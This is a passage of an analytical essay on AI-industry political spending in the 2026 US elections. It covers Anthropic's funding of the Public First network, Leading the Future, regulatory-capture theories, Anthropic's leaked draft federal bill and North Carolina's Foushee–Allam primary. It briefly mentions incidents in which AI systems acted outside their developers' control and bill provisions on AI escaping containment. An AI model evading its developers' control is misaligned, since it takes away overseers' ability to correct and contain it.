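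That money also fits the counterweight argument less well than the personal gifts do. A legislator under attack needs election ads, and Anthropic's restriction stops the company's $40 million from paying for them. The money could help defend her only indirectly, by covering the nonprofit's other costs or by making politicians believe that the network had a very rich backer.

### What Public First gained from the ambiguity

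For two months, many people believed that Anthropic's money would go to elections. When the restriction came out in April, Transformer argued that the ambiguity had given Public First a reputation for electoral firepower "without actually having to deploy it." Chamon and Kaplan's model supports this argument. A legislator deciding in March whether to sponsor an AI bill could only go by what she believed about the money. If she believed that Anthropic would pay to defend her, that belief had the same effect on her decision as the money would have.

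Legislators who rely on a defender that turns out to have no money face the attack alone, whereas an attacker's empty threat leaves its targets better off than they expected. Transformer itself suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's electoral backing. At that point, Public First's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending. By July they had spent $20.8 million, so the promised defense was real, but donors other than Anthropic paid for it.

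The ambiguity probably did not bring in most of that money. In February, Carson told the *New York Times* that his group had raised nearly $50 million. Even if this included Anthropic's $20 million, other donors had given almost $30 million by around the time of the first gift, too early for the misunderstanding to have had much effect. Public First Action's fastest reported fundraising, $20 million in ten days, came in late June, two months after the correction. Its organizers credited anger at the spending against pro-regulation candidates. The apparent backing also did not stop Leading the Future's campaign against Bores. Transformer's argument that this backing reassured politicians in the spring is plausible, but it is an inference, and the article quotes no legislator or donor who acted on the mistaken belief.

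### Whether Anthropic provoked the opposing money

Kovacevich disputes the order of events that the counterweight argument relies on. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Without that support, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." If he is right, Anthropic's support for those laws helped create the threat it was helping to defend legislators from.

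Anthropic's political spending began after Leading the Future launched in August 2025, so it cannot have been the cause. In September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reportedly said that the company was "actively working" on a super PAC strategy, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. On November 25, the *New York Times* reported that senior employees were discussing ways to spend money on politics, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*. The first gift came in February 2026.

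But Kovacevich's claim is about lobbying, and some of Anthropic's lobbying did come first. In 2024 the company tentatively supported an amended version of SB 1047, Scott Wiener's California bill on advanced AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Anthropic later endorsed other California bills.

The industry had plenty of other reasons to act. State legislatures considered nearly 1,100 AI bills in 2025, according to a count Jenkins cites, and Anthropic can have influenced very few of them. Colorado had already passed a broad AI law in 2024. The Senate's rejection of the moratorium in the summer of 2025 then removed the quickest way to stop such laws, and Leading the Future launched soon afterward. Meta announced its own California super PAC a day later. Andreessen Horowitz had also funded the same kind of operation in 2024 for crypto, an issue in which Anthropic played no part. Anthropic's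 lobbying may have added to the industry's alarm, but something like Leading the Future would probably have appeared anyway.

Even if Kovacevich were right, legislators in 2026 would have faced the same threat and had the same use for a defender. His point would matter more if each side's gifts prompted new ones from the other, but there is little sign of this. Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million, in early 2026, looks like the rest of an old pledge, since Astral Codex Ten had put the firm's commitment at $50 million the previous autumn. Greg Brockman then withheld the second half of his own pledge, and the lead super PAC reported no new donations between July and September, according to Hashim and Irwin.

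### Whether public opinion made the money unnecessary

Another objection is that the threat was real but could not have worked. Voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation, and no amount of PAC money can overcome that," Hashim and Irwin wrote in October 2026. Carson has relied on the same idea, telling NOTUS that his side had "$50 million and 85% of the public sentiment" against $100 million and 15%. In the model's terms, the objection is that *v* was already greater than *m*, so *d* was not needed.

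Events in 2025 give it some support. The industry failed twice that year to get a moratorium on state AI laws through Congress, before Public First had spent anything significant. Bores was nowhere near the front of his race when Leading the Future chose him as its first target, and the attention helped his campaign (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

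But voters can favor a policy without voting on it. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, Rogelberg reported in June 2026. Someone who wants AI rules but votes on the cost of living will do little to reward a candidate for supporting them. Attack ads that leave AI out will not remind that voter of the issue either. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, all voters dislike the policy the interest group wants, and the group still gets some of it. The moratorium votes do not settle the matter, because Leading the Future had barely begun to spend when Congress held them. Public First appeared about three months after its opponent, so nobody saw how legislators would have behaved under a full campaign of threats with no one to defend them.

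Voters rank AI low among their concerns, which also suggests a better reason for Anthropic's restricted gifts than defending particular candidates. In July Anthropic wrote that it was trying to "raise the salience" of the debate, or make people care more about it. Public education can do that without election ads. If it succeeds, candidates gain more votes by supporting AI rules and need less money spent on protecting them.

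By then the need for a counterweight had shrunk. Pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections by late June, against $22 million from groups such as Leading the Future, according to the Transformer figures that Rogelberg cites. In the autumn Leading the Future even spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin attribute much of the change in mood to incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control. The counterweight argument is therefore much stronger for Anthropic's first $20 million than for its second. Anthropic gave the first when Leading the Future had a large lead in money and few politicians had tested its threats.

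## The charge that the money buys rules that favor the lab

Leading the Future presented Public First's support for candidates as a reason to distrust them. During the 2026 New York primary, Josh Vlasto called Alex Bores "bought and sold" by Anthropic, its investors, the effective altruism movement (whose members have long funded AI safety work) and a network of dark money groups. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi's *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (2026) reported that in June he said Anthropic and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reported that a spokesperson for the group put the sum at $21 million.

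The insult rests on an economic claim. If Anthropic would profit from the rules these candidates support, then its gifts are an investment and its warnings about AI help promote those rules. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had already attacked the company's motives in October 2025, before it gave any money to Public First. He accused it of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated companies instead of the public, and of encouraging state laws that hurt startups. A week later, Dario Amodei released a statement that Fortune (2025) took to be aimed at Sacks. When Anthropic proposed stricter rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that it wanted "to lock in its own dominance."

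The New York legislature had already passed Bores's RAISE Act when Leading the Future announced its campaign against him in November 2025. Public First registered its lead super PAC only on December 12, according to Citation Needed. Calling Bores "bought" therefore gets the order of events wrong. Anthropic's $40 million also could not pay for election ads, although its employees' donations could.

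But donors can gain without changing a politician's mind, by helping candidates who already agree with them win. Chris Larsen, who pledged about $3.5 million on Bores's behalf, said he was responding to threats from OpenAI's side, but he is also an investor in Anthropic, which the resulting laws would affect. So the charge depends on whether the laws would profit Anthropic and whether Public First pursues the same laws as the company.

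### Why a company might want rules

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, gives a general reason why companies would pay for regulation even though they usually complain about it. Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices in ways that industries cannot on their own. A few companies with a great deal at stake will organize to get such help, while members of the public, who each lose a little, will not. Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts rules that suit the established labs as a group, such as a license that newcomers struggle to obtain.

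The established labs disagree about the rules, however, so a theory about competition between companies is more useful here. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can gain from a measure that costs it money if its competitors' costs rise more. Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to what Anthropic spends on serving each customer and $3 to what its rivals spend. If the market price then rises by $2, Anthropic earns $1 more on every customer it keeps. A company following this strategy would push for laws requiring what it already does and its rivals do not, and would oppose exemptions for small competitors.

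Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in the federal government, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such laws attract sincere support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds. Bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed legal liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could reward politicians who did. Yandle's theory predicts that safety campaigners and Anthropic will support many of the same laws and then quarrel over details that affect the company's profits.

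Unlike a bootlegger, Anthropic argues the moral case itself, under its own name. Still, the alliance Yandle describes is easy to find. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI alongside two safety groups, Encode and Secure AI Project, while OpenAI objected to the wording. The alliance alone does not show who benefits, so each policy has to be examined separately.

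### Who would pay for each policy

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the Advanced AI Framework, a much more detailed proposal than the priorities it had announced in February. The framework's duties would apply only to developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

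The table applies those thresholds to the six main policies. The costs are inferred from what each policy would make companies do, not measured.

| Policy | Whom it binds | Likely cost to Anthropic | Likely cost to smaller, open-weight and foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Developers above the framework's thresholds | Low, since it already publishes much of this | None for small firms; some for large rivals that publish less, including foreign ones |
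| Independent testing | Developers above the thresholds | Moderate: fees, staff time and published criticism | None for small firms; moderate for large open-weight and foreign developers |
| Government power to block a release | Developers above the thresholds | Possibly very high, if it delays a leading model | None for small firms; very high for large open-weight developers; hard to enforce abroad |
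| Chip export controls | Sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment; no size threshold for AI developers | Low, with a likely gain from weaker foreign competition | Low for small US firms; high for Chinese labs, open-weight or not |
| Measures against copying models | Reporting channels for developers above the thresholds; wider curbs could reach a copier of any size | Low, with a direct gain | High for labs that train on a rival's outputs without permission, whatever their size |
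| Opposition to preemption | No one directly; state laws keep their own thresholds | Moderate: several sets of rules at once | Low under state frontier laws; possibly high for small firms under other state AI laws |

The charge best fits chip controls and measures against copying. Anthropic sells no chips, and the controls would hold back Chinese labs that compete with it. Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company gives up "significant short-term revenue" by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. But that loss comes from Anthropic's own sales policy, and export controls on chips would not add to it.

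Copying here means distillation, which is training a new model on an existing model's answers. The framework proposes channels through which large developers could report distillation attacks to the government and to each other. In July Anthropic went further and supported efforts to "curb illicit model access and distillation attacks." Such curbs would protect a product the company spends heavily to build. They also have a safety rationale, since a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, but Anthropic would want the protection even if every copy were harmless.

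The power to block a release is the part of the framework least consistent with the charge. An agency could seek to stop a developer from releasing further models until it had corrected a violation, and in extreme cases to restrict models already in use. Fines would grow with the developer's worldwide revenue. A company at the frontier tends to reach each new level of dangerous ability early, so it would be among the first subject to this power. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, and calls Anthropic's answer "sharply different." A lab that only wanted lenient rules could have supported something closer to OpenAI's proposal.

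Even so, the blocking power would be hardest on companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can often remove the safeguards from these models, and the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded, while Anthropic can withdraw Claude from its own servers. A large open-weight developer might therefore have to prove much more before release than Anthropic would. That difference may be justified on safety grounds, since a mistake with an open model is permanent, but it would also help a company that keeps its models closed.

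Transparency duties fall between these cases. The framework would require a safety framework, a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) with each major release, and a risk report every six months. Anthropic already does much of this, as the raising-rivals'-costs theory would predict, but so do its main competitors. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state bills that became law were the more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice," while stricter bills failed. A law that requires what most large labs already do gives Anthropic little advantage over them and probably gives the public little new protection.

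The charge was more persuasive in February, when Anthropic was asking mostly for policies that would burden it little. By June its proposals also included independent testing and the power to block, the two measures most likely to interfere with its own business.

### The reply that only the largest developers would be covered

Anthropic's main answer to Sacks is that California's SB 53, which it supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that damaging startups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers.

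The thresholds support him. Compliance work costs roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so it normally takes a larger share of the small one's revenue. If a compliance program cost $10 million a year, it would take about 0.14% of revenue at Anthropic, whose sales were running at $7 billion a year in October 2025. It would take 20% at a startup with $50 million in sales, but the startup would be exempt. A company just above the $500 million threshold would pay 2%, fourteen times Anthropic's share but still modest.

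Anthropic's own proposals have also become more generous to smaller companies, the opposite of what a company trying to burden small rivals would do. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The 2026 framework raised the threshold to $500 million.

The exemption addresses only part of the charge, because small startups are not the rivals that threaten Anthropic most. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies the framework would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. A newcomer trying to join them would probably have to spend more than $1 billion a year on research, and it would be subject to the rules from then on, even if it had no revenue. Any rule aimed at the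 most powerful models will have this effect. But a $10 million program is only 1% of a $1 billion research budget, so it is unlikely to keep anyone out. A blocked release would do much more harm, especially to a newcomer with a single product.

The size thresholds also don't apply to the other state laws that Anthropic helps preserve by opposing preemption. The moratorium it opposed in 2025 would have stopped many kinds of state AI laws, not just those on frontier models. A state law on hiring software or chatbots may apply to a company with twenty employees. This is the best evidence for Sacks's complaint about startups, since Anthropic can support an exemption in SB 53 and still help keep other laws that have none. Anthropic said it opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal standard in exchange, and Amodei says he would prefer one national standard to a patchwork. But Anthropic's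 *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for that standard to leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection, so small firms would still face different rules in different states.

### The draft bill that divided Anthropic from its allies

Safety groups and Anthropic had wanted much the same laws, so until October 2026 one could learn little about the company's motives from their public positions. On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates who had been on Anthropic's side attacked the bill. Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode had stood with the company in Massachusetts, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

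*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft never mentioned Anthropic. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed where it came from and described it as a translation of the Advanced AI Framework into legal language, made for a small number of congressional offices.

The draft was strict in some respects. It used the framework's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the one in California's law, and required outside evaluations every 180 days. But it was weaker than the framework's more demanding options on three subjects.

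The framework had warned that labs might shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggested preventing this with licenses, ratings, pooled funding and random assignment. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the lab could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) notes that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

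To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court could suspend the model for 45 days at first. It would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Requiring a court was consistent with the framework, which had listed court enforcement as a possible safeguard, but the high burden of proof was new.

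The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under the framework, preemption is acceptable only in exchange for a federal law at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. Hashim argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, because it barred states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. However, he preferred the draft's provisions on security and on AI systems that escape containment.

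Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He defended the rest of the draft as a compromise in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the harm thresholds came from California law, that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that put no limits on regulation. Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, replied that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Cimino gave as Anthropic's condition for preemption, and that the company appeared to be putting its business interests first.

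The draft is good evidence that Anthropic's interests affect what it proposes, but it points to a different interest from the one Sacks described. A company trying to burden its rivals would want demanding evaluators and a powerful regulator, because it would expect to satisfy them more easily than its rivals could. Anthropic's draft would have eased the rules for OpenAI and Google as well, which is closer to Stigler's prediction of regulation that suits the established companies as a group. The draft would also have moved Anthropic toward the single federal framework that Leading the Future wants.

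Hashim thinks the draft reflects fear of the government more than greed. Anthropic had already lost its Defense Department contract. Mowshowitz adds that the government had shown with Anthropic's Fable 5 that it could take down a model without any formal procedure. A company with that experience has reason to want a judge involved, even if it sincerely wants dangerous models stopped. But protecting itself from officials is still self-interest, and the draft protected the company better than it protected the public.

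The episode also counts against Vlasto's description of Bores. Hashim links to a post by Bores among the criticisms of the draft. Bores had lost his primary by then and may have had less reason to be careful, but a politician whom Anthropic had bought would probably not attack its bill in public.

### Why motive does not settle a policy's merit

A law can be good even if a sponsor supports it for selfish reasons. Whether a ban on Sunday liquor sales reduces drunkenness depends on what drinkers do, and the bootleggers' profits are little evidence either way. Similarly, the case for chip controls depends on how much the chips would add to China's military and intelligence capabilities, regardless of how the controls affect Anthropic's market share.

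Agreement from people without the same stake is some evidence that a policy has merit. Bullock is a useful example because he has no AI model to sell and he criticized Anthropic's draft, so he was not simply following the company. The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, included three years of preemption for state laws on AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July, in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. That was close to Anthropic's stated position on preemption.

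The same law can also serve both a lab's interests and the public's. Anthropic pays for precautions that the law does not require, such as filters against biological weapons research, and it delayed the wide release of its Mythos model. A rival that skips these steps saves money. A law requiring them of every large lab would remove Anthropic's disadvantage and might also make the public safer. It would raise rivals' costs in Salop and Scheffman's sense, but those costs would pay for precautions the rivals had skipped.

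Amodei has used such precautions to defend the company's motives. After the leak, he answered Calvin with a list of acts that he said had cost Anthropic money and improved safety. The list included its work on SB 53, and he said Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. Calvin's own list included the draft bill and $500 billion in deals for computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the acts on Amodei's list were costly but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. Such sacrifices make it harder to believe that safety is only a sales pitch, but they cannot show that a particular clause in a bill is free of self-interest. The clauses on evaluators and courts suggest that outsiders should check each one.

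Leading the Future's donors have interests of their own. Greg Brockman is president of OpenAI, which would be subject to every duty in Anthropic's framework. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and in many startups, so it could gain both from lighter rules on frontier models and the removal of state laws that apply to smaller companies. Bellan (2026), in *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*, also names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, as a backer, but the super PAC's filing for 2025 lists no gift from him. Preemption appeals to these donors for the same reason that chip controls appeal to Anthropic, which is that it would cost them almost nothing. Other people would bear any loss of protection.

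## The view that both sides are industry money

Many campaign finance reformers and progressives oppose both networks because the donors on each side would gain or lose from AI laws. These critics argue that if people with a stake in AI companies fund the campaigns both for and against strict rules, Congress will settle on something the companies can accept, whichever side wins.

The Campaign Legal Center set out this view in its September case study, which groups donors by their stake in AI rather than by the laws they want. It counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as "Big AI." The Center argues that when such a small group dominates the discussion of its own regulation, companies "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for," and the public's concerns come second. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers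 in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and quality of life.

In *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, published by the consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) counted $517 million in reported company spending on the 2026 midterms by the end of March, already more than in the whole 2024 cycle. Companies in crypto, technology and online betting supplied $294 million of it. Most of that went to three super PACs that each put one industry's interests ahead of either party: Fairshake for crypto, Leading the Future for AI and Win for America for betting. AI and other large technology companies accounted for only $60 million of the total, including $50 million that Andreessen Horowitz gave to Leading the Future.

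Public First is not on Claypool's list, but that doesn't rule out industry money, because he counted only what companies gave directly to super PACs, and Anthropic gave to a nonprofit. He mentioned Anthropic's first $20 million separately, as an example of money his totals missed. Public First resembles the groups on the list in having one issue and an arm for each party, but differs in asking for rules that would bind its best-known donor.

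### How two funded sides could narrow a debate

Suppose Congress could choose among five policies: a national law with few requirements, published safety reports, outside testing with the power to block releases, a halt to new data centers, and public ownership of AI companies. Leading the Future spends to elect candidates whose positions are close to the first, and Public First spends to elect candidates close to the second and third. A candidate who wants the fourth or fifth can expect no help from either network and might face attacks from both. As a result, fewer of the politicians who win will support those policies, even if voters like them.

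In *AI Is the New AIPAC*, published in The Nation, Andrabi (2026) calls for both of the omitted policies: a national moratorium on AI data centers, already proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, and eventually the nationalization of the industry. He regards the two networks as rival billionaires who agree on what matters most. He compares them to AIPAC and the crypto industry, which also spent heavily in primaries on ads that didn't mention their own issue. Andrabi discloses that he is communications director of Justice Democrats, a group that backed the losing candidate in the race he uses as his main example.

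A moratorium on data center construction is a good test of the argument because it would hurt companies on both sides. INDY Week, a newspaper in Durham, North Carolina, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning many new data centers. If the argument is right, pro-regulation money should tend to go to candidates who would let construction continue. The first AI contest of the 2026 primaries, in North Carolina's Fourth District, fits that prediction.

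### The Foushee and Allam primary

The district covers Durham and nearby towns and is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who represents it. Valerie Foushee won the seat in 2022 after beating Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner, by about nine points in the primary. Outside groups spent more than $3 million to help her. Dayen (2026), in The American Prospect, put AIPAC's share at $2.1 million. Just over $1 million came from a super PAC tied to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

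In December 2025 House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries made Valerie Foushee one of three co-chairs of a new party commission on AI and the "innovation economy." On December 11 she published a report on AI and job losses that asked AI companies for more information, according to her congressional office's *Foushee Releases Report on AI’s Impact on American Jobs* (2025). Allam started her second campaign against Foushee the same day.

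The main local dispute over AI concerned a developer's proposed data center on 190 acres near the town of Apex. It would have drawn about 300 megawatts. A retired environmental scientist living nearby told Dayen that this was three times what Apex and the neighboring community of New Hill used. Nearly 5,000 people signed a petition against the project. Allam opposed it and supported a national moratorium. Foushee told INDY Week that she did not support the project either, but that Congress should regulate data centers and local officials should decide on this one. So the candidates disagreed mainly about what the federal government should do, a narrower difference than Allam's campaign suggested.

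About 250 voters also signed an open letter asking the candidates to oppose the data center and reject "any donations or Super PAC support from the big tech lobby." The letter mentioned Bankman-Fried's money in 2022. Dayen described it as a grassroots effort, while INDY Week reported that Allam's campaign had promoted it. Allam agreed to its terms, but Foushee did not. After a town hall in January, a high school student asked Foushee to refuse AI money, and she answered, "My only pledge is to my citizens."

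Until late February, nearly all the outside money favored Allam. By mid-February, INDY Week had found more than $1 million from outside groups. The largest spender was American Priorities, a new super PAC that aimed to counter pro-Israel money and had not yet named its donors. Valerie Foushee complained about this spending in a campaign video, but she was also looking for outside help. Campaigns get around the ban on coordinating with super PACs by posting the messages they want on a public web page, known as a "red box." Foushee's campaign wrote on its page that voters needed to see on television that she was fighting the Trump administration's "attack on democracy" and that she "can't be bought."

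Jobs and Democracy started spending on the weekend of February 21, about ten days before the March 3 primary. It spent around $270,000 at first, by Dayen's account, and about $1.6 million by the end. According to Andrabi, its ads presented Foushee as an opponent of Trump and of the immigration agency ICE, much as her campaign had asked in its red box. None mentioned AI or the candidates' disagreement over a moratorium. A polling firm had recently asked voters in the district whether they would favor a candidate who supported "strong safeguards for AI," but nobody has said publicly who paid for the poll.

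*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai 2026), an investigation for the investigative group Bellingcat that covered more than 300 online video campaigns, found that AI super PACs in both networks often left AI out of their ads. In Texas, the Public First network supported a Republican with an ad friendly to Trump and a Democrat with one critical of him. According to Political Bytes (2026), a site that summarizes news reports, Brad Carson defends such ads by arguing that the cost of living and technology policy are the same subject, because voters worry that the economy works only for tech billionaires. That argument might justify an ad about tech billionaires and household bills, but not one about ICE.

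Allam made the money an issue. At a press conference in Apex, she said the industry had entered the race to clean up its image. Her last ad said that the company behind Foushee's ads had also "powered Trump's attacks on Iran," according to NOTUS's *Iran Is the Closing Message in a Contested Democratic Primary*. Foushee opposed those strikes, in which the military had used Anthropic's tools.

Foushee won by about 1,200 votes, less than one percentage point. Allam conceded the next day. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*, she said that AI lobbyists had "just bought" their first seat in Congress.

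The race was so close that the money may well have decided it. *Last-minute money boosts Allam in NC-04 Dem primary, but Foushee holds edge* (Leslie and Kingdollar, 2026) reports that outside groups had spent $4.47 million by March 2, 53% of it for Foushee, or about $2.4 million for her and $2.1 million for Allam. Without Jobs and Democracy's money, the groups backing Foushee would have spent less than $800,000, and those backing Allam would have outspent them by almost three to one.

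Other changes since 2022 also helped Allam. New district lines had removed about 22% of Foushee's 2022 voters and only 5% of Allam's. Michigan Public's *Nida Allam concedes to Valerie Foushee in closely-watched primary* (2026) reported that Foushee's past support from AIPAC had become a liability because of the war in Gaza, and that the candidates disagreed over whether to abolish ICE. The AI money may also have turned some voters against Foushee, which would make its net effect smaller than the ads alone suggest.

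Outside spending on the two sides was nearly equal, so the race is a poor example of industry money overwhelming everyone else's. However, most of the groups that backed Allam did so for reasons other than AI, such as Israel or electing younger candidates. Their support allowed her to campaign on a moratorium, and another candidate with the same AI policy might not have received it.

In a statement after her win, Foushee listed regulating AI and overturning *Citizens United* among her priorities but did not promise to refuse future AI money. She thanked voters for rejecting "baseless attacks from out-of-state groups," though the biggest outside spender on her own side was also a national group. Before the primary, she had told INDY Week that "no contribution has ever influenced my vote."

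### The conflict of interest on the House commission

Jobs and Democracy's support for Foushee raised a particular problem because she was one of the commission's three co-chairs. Public First was also running $300,000 of ads praising another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer. Dayen pointed out that two-thirds of the people leading the Democrats' work on AI rules were therefore benefiting from ads that a leading AI company had partly paid for. He called this at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest. Justice Democrats put it more strongly in a fundraising email, *Don’t let an AI super PAC buy this election*, arguing that Foushee could not hold the industry accountable if it was bankrolling her.

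Even without a secret bargain, a co-chair who nearly lost her seat has reason to want the same group's help next time, and she could protect that help by avoiding proposals its donors dislike. Since Public First wants AI rules, this pressure would probably do more to make her support the rules it favors and neglect others, such as a moratorium, than to make her oppose regulation altogether. But Foushee declined to call for a moratorium before the PAC spent anything, so her position on data centers is not evidence that the money influenced her.

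Dayen, Andrabi and Allam's campaign all described Jobs and Democracy as Anthropic's super PAC. Michigan Public's *North Carolina Democrats latest to chart future of the party* (2026) more cautiously called it a group "connected to" the company. NOTUS corrected its description of the PAC's link to Anthropic but still called the PAC "Anthropic-backed." Anthropic had barred its gift from use in federal elections, but this restriction became public only in April, so none of them could have known about it in February or March. If Public First Action obeyed the restriction, Anthropic's corporate money did not pay for the Foushee ads. The large personal gifts from Dario Amodei and Anthropic's staff came in May and June, too late to have paid for them.

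The charge that Anthropic bought the seat therefore fails on the known evidence. The restricted gift may still have helped indirectly by covering the nonprofit's other costs. It may also have paid for the Gottheimer ads, which did not ask for votes. The correction matters less for the half of Dayen's argument about those ads.

The conflict of interest also partly remains, because a politician's gratitude depends on who she thinks helped her. In March, Foushee had every reason to think Anthropic had. After April, neither she nor her constituents could be sure who had. Almost all of the PAC's money at that stage had probably come through Public First Action, from donors it has not named. If those donors have no stake in AI, there was little conflict. But they may be AI company employees and investors, in which case Dayen was nearly right but named the wrong donor.

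For reformers who care about disclosure, this is arguably worse than what Dayen described, because voters in Durham could at least weigh the interests of a company they had heard of. Transformer called Public First's use of a nonprofit "even more striking" because Leading the Future's main super PAC names all its donors. However, the Campaign Legal Center's May complaint concerned only Leading the Future's party arms.

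### Public First's answer

Public First denies that the two sides are equivalent. Jobs and Democracy says on its website that it supports "Democrats who put people before Big Tech," and Sledge reports that the network says it wants tighter regulation than its rival does. The earlier policy comparison supports that claim, because outside testing and a government power to block releases would restrict the labs far more than anything Leading the Future has proposed. It therefore matters to the public which network wins. Treating all AI money as one bloc, as the Campaign Legal Center does, hides this difference.

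But a network can want stricter rules than Leading the Future and still leave out policies that many voters want. Public First may also have chosen Foushee for reasons unrelated to data centers. Its agenda concerns the safety of advanced models, and a co-chair of the AI commission is an obvious ally. INDY Week suggested that her appointment might explain the support. If so, Public First was not trying to stop a moratorium, but it still spent $1.6 million against the candidate who wanted one.

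Events later in the year count against the stronger claim that the two networks decide what politicians can discuss. Weigel (2026), in *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*, reported in July that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had announced a moratorium on data centers. A month earlier, Representative Frank Pallone, who was in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee if Democrats won the chamber, had proposed a national moratorium. Neither politician belongs to the party's left wing. Allam had campaigned on a moratorium and lost in March, but by July the idea was approaching the Democratic mainstream.

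The industry's spending may even have helped progressives. Weigel describes a tactic in which they first tell voters which groups to distrust, then answer those groups' attack ads by naming who paid for them. The tactic needs a wealthy opponent, and the AI super PACs were one. But it can also mislead voters. Denae Ávila-Dickson, who leads the climate group Sunrise, told Semafor that people who want a data center in a community will give $2 million to a candidate who will let them build it. That does not describe North Carolina, where Foushee said she opposed the Apex project and nobody had disclosed which company would use it.

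Claypool told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had drowned out the public, at least in elections. The idea is more plausible for the drafting of laws, which few voters follow. Dayen cites a Public Citizen count of more than 3,500 lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists.

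### What the reformers would change

The Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure of donors, stronger enforcement of the rule that super PACs must be independent of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending. Claypool supports the DISCLOSE Act, which would make groups that spend on elections name their large donors, and the Abolish Super PACs Act, which would cap donations to super PACs. Both ultimately want to undo *Citizens United*, and Claypool would do so by constitutional amendment.

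Disclosure would have made the most difference in North Carolina. It could have shown who paid for Foushee's ads and settled most of the argument about her conflict of interest. It would also have shown who was behind American Priorities, which spent about $1.1 million for Allam. Stricter independence rules could restrict red boxes, which let a campaign tell a super PAC what to say without breaking the ban on coordination.

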